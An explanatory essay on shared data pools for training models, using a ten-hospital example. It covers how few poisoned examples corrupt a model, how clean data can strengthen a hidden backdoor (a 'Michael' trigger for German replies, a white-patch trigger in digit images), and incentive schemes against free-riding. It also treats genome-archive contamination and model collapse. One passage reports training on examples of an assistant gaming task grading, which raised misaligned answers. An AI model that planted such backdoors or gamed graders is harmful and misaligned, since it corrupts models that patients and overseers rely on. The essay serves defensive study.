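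They also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers. Its F1 score, which falls both when the filter misses harmful answers and when it flags harmless ones, was 85.7%. Because the filter only checks what the model has already written, the false information remains in the weights. The filter also depends on the field having a large, searchable database of agreed facts. The ten hospitals have no such database for checking whether a particular scan shows a tumour.

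### Why a cap on each member's share gives no safety

A steward who limits how much of the pool any one member can supply may still not prevent poisoning. Suppose 100 contributors each supply 10,000 documents to a text pool, so that each supplies 1% of the million documents. One member could supply 250 poisoned documents using only 2.5% of their contribution, or 0.025% of the pool.

To keep every member below 250 documents, the steward would have to cap each member's share at 0.025%, and the pool would then need at least 4,000 members to reach its present size. If the pool doubled, the cap would have to halve and the minimum membership would rise to 8,000. In general, if k poisoned documents are enough to poison a model and the pool holds N documents, a safe cap is below k/N and the pool needs more than N/k members. A cap of 1% is safe only while the pool holds fewer than 25,000 documents,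 because 1% of 25,000 is 250.

The steward could instead cap the number of documents, for example at 200 per member. Two members acting together could get round this cap, as could one person with two accounts, and it would also limit what honest members can supply. Counting documents also ignores their length. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one web page into the training data could make the page longer.

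Specialised pools are too small for such a cap. According to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026), the seven healthcare datasets in FLamby, a benchmark for federated training, each come from two to six institutions. In one collection of skin images, the largest centre holds 9,930 images (53.4%) and the smallest holds 351 (1.9%). The figure of 250 comes from text and may be quite wrong for skin images. But if a few hundred poisoned images were enough, even the smallest centre could supply them, and the steward could prevent this only by refusing many of that centre's images.

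Anthropic argues that these findings help attackers less than one might think, because attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any material into the training data at all, not getting in a particular amount. This is reasonable for the open web, although some attackers do get material in that way. In a pool, however, every member has already overcome that difficulty, because the purpose of membership is to supply data.

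A cap still limits the damage from a careless member with many wrong labels, because correct data from other members can outweigh ordinary errors. It also keeps one supplier from dominating the pool. But a member's share is a poor measure of the harm that member could do on purpose. A rule that checks small contributors lightly and large ones thoroughly would suit the risk of careless errors but do almost nothing about deliberate poisoning.

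### Poison that needs clean data to work

Adding clean data may fail to dilute a backdoor, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it created one.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German.

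The effect was smaller for behaviour that matters more for safety. The poisoned examples came from a dataset in which an assistant games the grading of small tasks, and each began with an instruction that asked the model only to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers (broadly, answers showing harmful aims) to 7% of general questions asked under that instruction, up from 4% before training. The figure was 16% when poisoned examples made up 20% of the training set and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary instruction. It stayed at about 4% when the questions were asked under the ordinary instruction.

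The hostile hospital's scans help explain this. They all carry the mark and the label "no tumour", so a model trained on them alone can reduce its error to zero by always answering "no tumour", without learning to detect the mark. Once the other hospitals add correctly labelled, unmarked scans that show tumours, that answer is often wrong, and the mark becomes the best guide to when the expected label is "no tumour".

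Clarke and colleagues express the idea as a ridge regression, a method that fits a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. Their version has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so either could account for the hidden trait. The task is assumed to be the much larger feature, which means that a small coefficient on it is enough to fit the data, and the penalty favours that solution. The model then associates German with number lists, and nothing happens in a conversation that mentions Michael but has no number lists in it. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. The fraction of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation is

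L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty holds back the task and the trigger, with a much smaller than c.

For illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of exactly the same kind raises it to about 0.76. With the same number of clean examples but only 250 poisoned ones, L is near 0.14, so the formula also implies that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Only the general pattern means much, since the constants were not measured.

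The experiments confirm that similarity matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean examples in the grading experiment with four general-purpose datasets, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 16% to between 6% and 10%. This is a problem for data pools, because their members usually send the same kind of data in the same format. The ten hospitals all send labelled lung scans, the sort of clean data that strengthens the effect most.

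Their test on images is the closest to the hospital case. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and labelled those pictures as 7. The patch fooled a small classifier on new pictures of these five digits whether or not the classifier had also trained on clean pictures. But training on clean pictures made the backdoor more general. On digits that had not been poisoned, such as 8 and 9, the patch produced a 7 in 9.8% of cases without the clean pictures and in 60.5% with them.

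Before admitting a contribution, a steward can test it by training a small model on it together with data the pool already holds. This would be safer than training on the contribution alone, because the poison in these experiments could have passed that test and then done its damage in the pool. The steward still has to guess what trigger to test for.

It is too early to say how often this happens outside the laboratory. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, of about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they made the poison themselves. They didn't test pretraining, and nearly all their runs fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. In the German experiment, the effect vanished when they switched to a simpler training algorithm. One of the two models learned to answer in German without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples, which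 the regression cannot explain. Once the average batch held less than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again.

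## Why contributors free-ride and how rules can reward contribution

The hostile hospital may need only a few hundred poisoned scans to corrupt the model, but an accurate model needs far more good scans, and each of the other nine hospitals has a reason to let the rest supply them. Karimireddy and colleagues calculated how severe this free-riding becomes in a simple pool, and later researchers have proposed several remedies. Nearly all of that work is mathematics and simulation. Genomics and clinical research offer about thirty years of experience with real contributors, but no controlled comparisons.

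### What one hospital collects alone

The calculation gives each member a utility, a number for how well off it is. Utility equals the accuracy of the model the member receives minus what the member spent on data. For a member working alone,

u(m) = a − 2√(k/m) − c·m

where m is the number of examples, c is the cost of each, and k measures how hard the task is. The first two terms are the accuracy, which climbs towards a ceiling, a, as m grows.

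Each further example adds √k/m^(3/2) to the accuracy, a little less than the one before. The member stops when the next example would add only as much as it costs. Setting √k/m^(3/2) equal to c gives

m* = k^(1/3) · c^(−2/3)

Suppose a = 0.95, k = 1 and c = 0.001 for the ten hospitals. Alone, each hospital labels 100 scans and reaches an accuracy of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Subtracting 0.10 for the scans leaves it a utility of 0.65.

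### What happens when everyone gets the full model

Now the steward trains one model on everyone's scans and gives it to all ten hospitals. Once the pool holds 100 scans, another one raises accuracy by just under 0.001. All ten hospitals would benefit, but the one that labels the scan would bear all the effort, which is equivalent to losing 0.001 of accuracy, so none of them labels another. The pool stops at 100 scans, whereas the hospitals would have labelled 1,000 in total if they had worked separately.

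If members' costs differ, the member with the lowest cost collects all the data. For example, if one of ten hospitals can label a scan for half what the others pay, it would collect about 159 scans on its own. The other nine would each have collected only 100, so they already have more than they would have paid for and contribute nothing. Each of them gets a utility of 0.79, while the hospital that collects the scans gets 0.71. Karimireddy and colleagues call this catastrophic free-riding and prove the general result that the pool collects no more data than its lowest-cost member would have collected alone.

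Free-riding is catastrophic for the amount of data collected, but the hospitals benefit. If ten hospitals with equal costs split the 100 scans evenly, each gets the same model as before for a tenth of the work, and each hospital's utility rises to 0.74. Their patients gain nothing because the model is no better. Real hospitals would probably contribute more than the theory predicts, as Ostrom's laboratory subjects did.

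### Tying the model to the contribution

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is accuracy shaping. The steward announces in advance how good a model each contribution will earn. A hospital that sends up to 100 scans gets only the model its own scans could produce. Beyond 100, each extra scan earns slightly more than 0.001 in accuracy, so sending it is always worth the cost. The schedule has to stop where the promised accuracy reaches that of a model trained on the whole pool, because the steward has nothing better to give. With m scans from each of ten hospitals, that point is where

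0.95 − 2/√(10m) = 0.75 + 0.001·(m − 100)

In the solution, each hospital contributes about 261 scans, or 2,610 in all, and the model's accuracy is 0.91. Collecting the scans reduces each hospital's utility by 0.26, to 0.65, the same as if it had stayed out. In general, contributors end up no better off than if they had stayed out, because the steward uses the entire gain from pooling to extract more data. The benefit goes to the people the model serves.

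If every hospital follows the incentives, none receives a weakened model, because the threat of receiving one is enough to make them contribute. Recruiting more hospitals would raise each one's contribution only a little further, to a limit of 300 scans, because accuracy cannot exceed 0.95.

The scheme can also support projects too expensive for any one member. If a scan cost 0.04, a hospital working alone would lose by labelling any, and full sharing would give it no reason to go first. Accuracy shaping could get the ten hospitals to contribute about 200 scans in total, giving an accuracy of 0.81. The pool could still stay empty, because a hospital earns nothing extra when the others have sent nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the steward prevent this by committing some data of its own.

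### Swapping scan for scan

*Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) proposes a simpler rule that needs neither money nor weakened models. Every pair of members swaps equal amounts of data, up to the size of the smaller collection. A hospital with 40 scans gets 40 from each partner that has at least that many.

The rule works because it multiplies the value of a hospital's effort. As long as each of the other nine hospitals has more scans than it does, labelling one more scan gets it nine more from them. With the same numbers as before, the ten hospitals can settle at 46 scans each.

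| Arrangement | Scans per hospital | Scans behind each model | Accuracy | Utility per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Full sharing, work split evenly | 10 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy shaping | 261 | 2,610 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| One-for-one swaps | 46 | 464 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Hospitals that wrote their own rules would choose the swaps, which give them the highest utility. A health ministry or a patients' group would prefer accuracy shaping, which gives the best model. So the choice of mechanism depends on who has a say in it. Following Ostrom's principle that users should make the rules could, in this case, lead to a worse model for patients.

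Swapping doesn't guarantee 46 scans, however. Any common level from 10 to 46 is stable, because a hospital that goes above the others gets nothing extra from them. The steward therefore has to work out the highest stable level and announce it. Hakim and colleagues give a fast method for finding this level from members' reported costs and needs. They prove that members have no reason to lie if the steward can exclude anyone who falls short of the announced amount. Without that power, a member can gain by understating how much it is willing to collect.

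### What the calculations assume

Accuracy shaping requires the steward to know what a scan costs each member. A hospital with low labelling costs has a reason to claim high ones, since high-cost hospitals can contribute less. Karimireddy and colleagues develop a version for two cost levels in which the steward discourages this by giving high-cost members a worse model than the pool could provide, so some honest members receive the weakened model.

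Even with known costs, a steward in medicine would find the threat hard to defend. A small hospital that contributes only 200 scans would get a model with an accuracy of 0.85 while the steward held one with 0.91. The weaker model would give about six more wrong results per hundred patients, who had no part in the decision. If the hospitals suspect that the steward would relent, the threat stops working and they can go back to waiting.

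Both schemes also accept the data members report without checking it. Under one-for-one swaps, a member could get nine real scans for one fabricated scan, and under accuracy shaping, a fabricated scan earns as much as a real one. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that a steward would need to verify the data. Some later schemes build a check into the reward. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) describes rewards under which each member does best by submitting its real data, provided the others do the same, and earns more for a larger honest dataset. None of these schemes deters poisoners, since they already want to contribute.

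Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Realistic Mechanisms That Incentivize Federated Participation and Contribution*, object that utility rises linearly with accuracy. The formula values a rise from 98% to 99% accuracy the same as a rise from 48% to 49%, although the first removes half of the remaining errors and the second removes about 2%. Their scheme lets the value of accuracy rise more steeply at high accuracy, leaves the raw data with its owners and adds money to the reward. It still gives a weaker model to members who contribute little.

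### When members' data differ

For hospitals, the most doubtful assumption is that all scans are equally useful. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) drops this assumption. In a version of the paper's example, two hospitals each need examples of two kinds of tumour. One kind makes up 98% of cases at the first hospital and 2% at the second, and the other kind has the opposite pattern. One scan from each hospital will usually cover both kinds. But if the second hospital sends nothing, the first has to keep labelling until the rare kind turns up, which takes about 50 scans on average. Neither hospital can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so the waste can persist.

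In this example, the cheap arrangement is also stable. Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other cases even the best stable arrangement can cost arbitrarily more than a planned one, and that sometimes no arrangement in which members commit to fixed amounts is stable. They propose a planner who decides how many examples each member should supply and reimburses the exact cost of those examples. Members then have no reason to misrepresent their data. Because the planner pays every contributor, the money has to come from outside the group.

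Other schemes move money or data between members according to what each one adds. The usual measure is the Shapley value, the average amount a member adds to the result across every order in which the members could have joined. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a rule that pays each member its Shapley share minus the benefit it already gets from the model. Members whose benefit exceeds their share pay the difference, which funds the payments to the rest, so the payments sum to zero.

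Calculating the measure exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires the value of every possible subset of members. Ten hospitals have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have over a million. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty members, so larger pools have to estimate the measure.

In *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, Akrami and Chaudhury (2026) study exchanges in which each member gets as much benefit as it gives to others, and no group could do better by leaving and trading among themselves. When members' datasets overlap, so that each adds less once the others are in, they found an algorithm that gets very close to such an exchange in reasonable time. When the datasets complement each other, as tissue images at one hospital and genetic markers at another might, they proved that the problem belongs to a class for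 which nobody knows a fast general method. This limits what pools can do, since complementary data is often the best reason to form one. The difficulty grows with the number of members, so a small consortium may still be able to find such an exchange.

### Losing out before the model is good

These results all describe where members end up, but federated training takes many rounds and the early models are poor. Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026), in *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, simulated members who adjust their contributions as training proceeds. After 200 rounds, 79% to 100% of them had lost more than they had gained, compared with training alone. The comparison somewhat favors training alone because it leaves out what that would have cost them.

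A rule that protects members by letting them contribute less once their losses reach a limit destroyed the pool in 56 of 57 simulation runs with tight limits, because everyone hit the limit before the shared model had become useful. Meghrazi and colleagues instead announce a grace period at the start and apply the limit only after it ends. They also let each member adapt the last layer of the model to its own data.

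After the grace period, members whose data were fairly similar did at least as well as they would have alone in 94 to 100% of checks. When the data were very different, the figure was 88% on one set of images, compared with 14% without the protections. It was 43% on another set, where some members already performed almost perfectly alone. A hospital that does that well alone has little reason to join under any rule unless somebody pays it. Some federated networks pay members in digital tokens.

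### Daily release in the Human Genome Project

Genomics faced the problem before most of this theory existed. David Haussler, who helped assemble the first human genome, recalled in Powell's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (2021) that successful investigators used to hold on to their data for as long as possible. An international project to sequence the whole genome could not work that way.

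In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to put human DNA sequence into public databases, ideally within 24 hours. A 1992 policy had allowed six months. The Bermuda Principles, as reproduced in *Genomic data sharing*, are slightly looser, calling for release "as soon as possible", with some centres releasing longer stretches automatically every day, and for immediate submission of finished sequence.

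*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of human genome data to biologists studying the nematode worm *C. elegans*, who had long shared unfinished results to check quality and coordinate their work. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, proposed daily release. The proposal also addressed a worry that gene patents would hold up research.

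Agreement was harder to reach than the worm biologists' example suggests. Some project scientists feared that early release would spread errors, and policies in Germany, Japan and France conflicted with it. But NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, so countries that wanted to stay in the project had to accommodate the principles by making exceptions to their own rules.

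In terms of the hospital formula, the funders paid c, so a laboratory with a grant to sequence part of the genome could not save its own money by waiting for the others. This is close to the reimbursement that Procaccia and colleagues recommend, and it probably explains much of why the full-sharing rule did not produce the collapse that theory predicts.

### The right to publish first

Contributors who shared data still risked losing the chance to publish first. Only one group can be the first to publish what a DNA sequence shows, and scientific careers depend on publications. In *Bermuda's Legacy*, Contreras (2010) analyses the genome policies with a framework that Ostrom helped to develop and lists publication priority among the five concerns that shaped them.

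The concern grew after Celera, a company that was sequencing the genome in competition with the public project, used the project's data. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, this and other disputes over the use of unpublished sequence led to a meeting in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in 2003. The resulting agreement divided the duties three ways:

- Funders should make free release a condition of the grant and pay for curation as well as sequencing.
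- Producers should release good data immediately and publish a description of the project that others can cite.
- Users may do what they like with the data but should cite its source and respect the producers' wish to publish the first full analysis.

The agreement asked producers to accept occasional breaches of etiquette by users as "a necessary risk". It relied on journals and funders to keep users fair through peer review.

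A publication embargo protects contributors more firmly. Under an earlier NIH policy, dbGaP released genetic studies at once, but for 12 months only the depositing investigators and their collaborators could publish on them. *Codifying Collegiality* describes this as an incentive to deposit promptly. NIH's 2014 genomic data policy replaced the embargo with a delay of up to six months before release, after which anyone may publish.

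Some other projects still use embargoes. *The European Reference Genome Atlas* describes a project whose members see new genomes immediately but may keep them out of public archives until the first publication, for at most two years. When the Dryad archive offered a one-year embargo with no questions asked, only 7.4% of depositing authors took it, according to *Troubleshooting Public Data Archiving*. However, most depositors were archiving data for a paper already in press, so they had less to lose than a laboratory releasing sequence data the day it was produced. An embargo on publishing also doesn't stop a company from training a model on the data without publishing a paper.

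### Credit for data that others reuse

In *A roadmap for equitable reuse of public microbiome data*, Hug, Hatzenpichler and colleagues (2025) observe that most scientists don't know the guidelines agreed at Fort Lauderdale, which date from when databases were several million times smaller. With a consortium of 167 microbiome researchers, they propose attaching a machine-readable tag to each public dataset. The tag would link to the creators' ORCID accounts (an ORCID is a researcher's permanent ID number) and show that the creators would like to hear from anyone planning to use the data.

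The tag makes a request easier to find and answer, but compliance is still voluntary. In *Give credit where credit is due, also for omics data*, de Vries and Peng (2026) describe a fungal genome portal that already asks users to get permission before using unpublished data. Nobody enforces the rule, and researchers regularly submit manuscripts that ignore it, sometimes publishing before the people who produced the data. For this reason, some scientists now delay releasing their data. De Vries and Peng want journals to require a table listing every dataset a paper uses, with a citation for published data and proof of permission for the rest. The table would let editors check compliance at the one point where a user needs their approval.

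Databases can also help contributors get credit. *The European Nucleotide Archive in 2024* describes how researchers can claim datasets under their ORCID, which matters because more and more data appear without a paper to cite.

### "Research parasites" and clinical data

The dispute was more bitter in clinical research. In a 2016 editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its editor Jeffrey Drazen and deputy editor Dan Longo warned of "research parasites", people who build their work on data others gathered. According to *From Rosalind Franklin to Barack Obama*, the phrase drew many letters and blog posts, and the two editors then published a more nuanced view. Emmert-Streib, Dehmer and Yli-Harja (2016) defended sharing in *Against Dataism and for Data Sharing of Big Biomedical and Clinical Data*, starting from the premise that medicine exists to benefit patients. *Hiding in plain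 sight* recounts how other scientists adopted the insult and founded the Research Parasite Awards for good secondary analysis.

Someone who reanalyses a trial's data and contributes nothing in return is a free rider by definition. But they leave the data intact, and they may catch a mistake or answer a question the original team never asked. The investigators bear the loss, since they spent years recruiting patients and may see others publish the follow-up papers. That is a fair reason to give them credit or a head start, but not to keep the data closed for good.

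Most research data stays closed, even when authors promise to share it. In 2022 Gabelica and colleagues requested the data behind 1,792 papers that offered it on reasonable request. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* reports that 93.1% of the authors contacted refused or never answered, and 6.9% sent usable data. De Vries and Peng did better with authors in their own field, but still got data in fewer than half of cases.

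Journal rules on data sharing have changed what authors write more than what they do. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* compares 65 trials from before a policy by an international committee of medical editors with 65 from after it. None of the earlier trials had a data-sharing statement, while 11 of the later ones did. The researchers obtained data from two trials in each group. Five of the later statements offered data on request, but the researchers could not reach any of those teams through the procedure given in the team's own statement.

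Two studies of the PLOS journals, which have stricter rules, found something similar. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten authors for data. Four refused, and all four still refused after a reminder that the journal required sharing. PLOS later made every author state where the data were. Federer, Belter and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing in PLOS ONE*, examined 47,593 papers published under that rule and found that missing statements became rarer over time, but only about 20% of the statements pointed to a repository, the option PLOS preferred.

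Researchers themselves report much higher rates of sharing. In the survey behind *Codifying Collegiality*, 89% said they always supplied data as an online supplement when a journal required it. The survey covered different people and a different kind of request, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a steward would be unwise to rely on members' own reports of what they share.

### Mandates, credit or reciprocity

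The genome project and the clinical journals both mandated data sharing, so a mandate alone can't explain why the genome project succeeded and the journals mostly failed. The genome funders paid for the data, made release a condition of the money, and dealt with a limited number of large centres whose deposits anyone could look up. A journal editor doesn't pay for the data and has little leverage over an author once the paper is published, so an author who ignores an emailed request for the data a year later loses nothing.

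Reciprocity probably helped too. The sequencing centres needed one another's data to coordinate their work, whereas a surgeon who has finished a trial seldom needs anything from the person asking for the records. Its effect is hard to judge because the centres were also under pressure from their funders. The worm biologists are better evidence, since they were sharing before any such mandate, but they were a small community whose members depended on each other.

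Some clinical networks have tried to create that dependence. *Strength in Numbers* describes how the WorldWide Antimalarial Resistance Network, starting in 2011, set up study groups in which anyone with relevant malaria data could join the analysis and receive recognition for it. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, makes acknowledging contributors a condition of access. There is little evidence that credit works without such a condition or a shared project. The 2025 and 2026 proposals are too new to show whether they bring in more data.

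This suggests that the ten hospitals should look for a funder to pay for the labelling before they threaten anyone with a worse model. The funder could release the money as labelled scans arrive, which is easy to monitor. But this would again tempt hospitals to fabricate scans, so part of the budget would have to go on checking them.

Contributors who are paid or pressured to share data also tend to deliver whatever the funder counts. *Strength in Numbers* warns that researchers who share only because they must may do the minimum and leave out information that others need to use the data. *A decade‐scale audit of microbiome AI‐readiness* found this problem in microbiome research, where scientists upload their sequences but often fail to describe the samples properly, leaving much of the data public but unusable.

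## How a pool loses quality without anyone meaning harm

Contributors who willingly send real data still send mistakes. In 2022 researchers submitted 170,621 genomes to the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs the public DNA archive GenBank. NCBI's screening software found DNA that did not belong to the named organism in 20,739 of them, about one in eight, according to *Rapid and sensitive detection of genome contamination at scale with FCS-GX* (Astashyn, Tvedte and colleagues, 2024). Contamination is one of the ways a pool can decay while everyone acts in good faith.

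### Wrong labels, old records and clashing codes

Correct labels from other hospitals largely cancel out random mistakes, but not consistent ones. If the radiologists at one hospital always label a certain harmless scar as a tumour, the model learns the same error from every scan they send with that scar, and the other nine hospitals may have too few such scans to correct it.

Label errors also distort testing. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a model that judges every scan correctly scores 95%, and a model that has learned the radiologists' habitual mistake can score higher.

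Some records seem correct when a hospital submits them but later prove wrong or out of date. A patient whose scan was labelled "no tumour" may return a year later with a tumour that, in hindsight, was visible on that scan. The hospital corrects its own file, but the pool keeps the old label unless somebody sends an update. Medical definitions also change, so similar scans from different decades may have different labels even though each radiologist followed the definitions in use at the time.

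Hospitals may also record the same thing in different ways. A blood glucose level of 5.5 millimoles per litre is about 99 milligrams per decilitre, so a column that mixes the two units can make healthy patients appear to be dying. Differences in meaning are harder to spot. One hospital might record "no tumour" when a radiologist saw nothing, and another when a biopsy found nothing.

### Foreign DNA in the genome archives

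Contamination in a sample leads to wrong labels in the data. A sample of turkey tissue also carries bacteria, and the people who handle it leave traces of their own DNA. The sequencing machine reads all the DNA as short fragments, which software joins into longer pieces wherever they overlap. Bacterial fragments mostly form small, separate pieces, which the researchers submit to GenBank under the name "turkey".

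In *Terminating contamination*, Steinegger and Salzberg (2020) searched for such pieces by comparing the archive with itself. Animal DNA should almost never closely match DNA from a bacterium or a plant, so their program flagged short pieces that matched a longer piece from a different kingdom of life. It flagged 2,161,746 entries (0.54%) in GenBank and 114,035 (0.34%) in RefSeq, a smaller collection that NCBI selects by stricter standards.

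The turkey genome had the most contaminated pieces of any genome in RefSeq, at 6,698. Well-studied genomes were contaminated too. The reference genome of *C. elegans*, the worm whose researchers pioneered daily data release, contained about 4,000 letters of DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*.

These counts were too low, because the program did not count contamination within a kingdom, such as one animal's DNA in another's genome. Astashyn and colleagues later found about six times as much contamination in GenBank using a more sensitive program, though the archive had also grown by then.

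Breitwieser, Pertea and colleagues (2019), in *Human contamination in bacterial genomes has created thousands of spurious proteins*, searched RefSeq's roughly 130,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria) for one contaminant, human DNA, and found it in 2,250. The share of contaminated genomes rose from 0.7% in 2015 to 2.8% in 2018.

Filters against human DNA already existed. They compared each fragment with the human reference genome, but the reference at the time lacked many copies of the repeated sequences that make up more than half of human DNA. Fragments from the missing copies did not match the reference closely enough for the filters to detect them.

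### How copying multiplies an error

The human fragments then spread into protein databases. Annotation software looks for stretches of DNA that could code for a protein, and it sometimes found one in a human fragment and recorded it as a bacterial protein. Later software used the databases as a guide, so the same stretch in another contaminated genome could match a "known" bacterial protein. Breitwieser and colleagues found 3,437 of these false entries. One group of identical proteins appeared in 59 genomes.

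Steinegger and Salzberg found 185 nearly identical proteins in widely separated groups of bacteria, but the DNA behind them matched the domestic sheep. The proteins recurred only because the same contaminant had entered many laboratories. Such contamination can mislead biologists, who normally take a protein that is nearly the same in many distant species to be important because evolution has preserved it.

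A rough calculation shows how much copying can matter. Suppose experts label a share 1 − c of new entries from scratch and are wrong at rate e. For the remaining share c, software copies the label of a similar recent entry and spoils a correct label at rate m. The error rate x among new entries then settles at

x = (c·m + (1 − c)·e) / (1 − c·(1 − m))

If both e and m are 1% and software labels 90% of entries, x climbs to about 9%, because later entries copy earlier errors. If software labels only half, x stays near 2%. Hospitals that let their current model suggest labels for new scans face the same problem if radiologists approve the suggestions without checking them carefully.

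Copied errors can also cause the tools meant to remove them to flag the wrong data. Astashyn and colleagues report that Steinegger and Salzberg's program flagged 22,013 sequences in a 2009 mouse genome because they matched contaminated sequences, including a plant sequence that contained mouse DNA. A steward who deleted everything the program flagged could have removed real mouse DNA and kept the contaminated plant sequence.

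### When models train on the output of models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, a decline over successive generative models that each learn from data an earlier one produced. The models first lose rare cases. Eventually their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

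A bell curve is the simplest model that shows this. Take n = 100 measurements, such as tumour diameters, from a population with variance σ², where variance is a measure of spread. Then fit a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make these 100 measurements most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the measurements from their own mean x̄:

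s² = (1/n)·Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

On average this is slightly too small, because x̄ sits closer to these particular points than the true mean does. The expected value is

E[s²] = (1 − 1/n)·σ² = 0.99σ²

If we discard the measurements, draw 100 new points from the fitted curve and fit again, the expected variance shrinks by another factor of 0.99. After 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

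Most runs do worse than that. Chance moves the variance up or down in every round, and a few high-variance runs pull up the average. The median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the average at 100%, but the median run still falls to about 36%. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with this correction the variance eventually shrinks to zero.

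Rare cases can vanish much sooner. A tumour type that makes up 0.5% of cases is missing from about 61% of random samples of 100. If the next model learns the types only from such a sample, it will never generate that tumour, and neither will its successors.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models predicted the original test text less accurately. Their output contained more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

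### Keeping the old data

In the bell-curve example, each round throws away everything that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic because new text on the web joins the old text. They compared the two cases in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. If each round's data replace the last, the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulate, it is the first error multiplied by

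1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds the error has grown 100-fold with replacement and about 1.63-fold with accumulation. The data from round i make up only 1/i of the set at that point, so their noise shifts the model by 1/i as much. The formula squares this because it measures squared error.

The loss is therefore bounded, but in this calculation a steward who ignored the machine-made data and used only the original set would have avoided it, keeping the error at 1.

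Their experiments mostly match the formula. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse when each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, but not when the stories accumulated. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether human writing would keep its variety. With pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated faces.

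The bell curve also keeps much more of its variance when the old points stay. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove that its expected variance then never falls below (1 − 2/n)·σ². With n = 100 original points, that minimum is 98% of σ², however many machine-made points are added.

So the two 2024 papers disagree more about what happens to old data than about mathematics. They also use "collapse" differently. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions, some of them conflicting, in 28 papers. They consider the worst predictions unrealistic because these assume developers delete old data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

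Keeping old data doesn't protect every kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that under standard smoothness conditions, later models stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also construct cases that break these conditions, in which the first model is excellent but the second may already be poor, even though all the real data remain. They think neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately, so these cases show the limits of the theory more than they predict what will happen in practice.

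Fresh real data help further, even if nobody can tell them from the machine-made data. In Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve model, any fixed share of real data in each new batch eventually brings the estimate to the true value. If less than half of each batch is machine-made, the estimate of the mean improves at the best possible rate. Above half, it improves more slowly, and very slowly as the machine-made share nears 100%. Detecting machine-made data is therefore most useful when they make up most of each batch.

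Some machine-made text is useful. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models on different mixtures of data. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third web pages rephrased by another model and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style chapters that another model had made up from keywords did notably worse than those trained on web text. A mixture with two thirds of these chapters was also worse, but a mixture with one third was better once the training set passed about 20 billion tokens. Rephrased pages may work better because they keep much of what a person wrote, while invented chapters contain only what the generating model had already learned.

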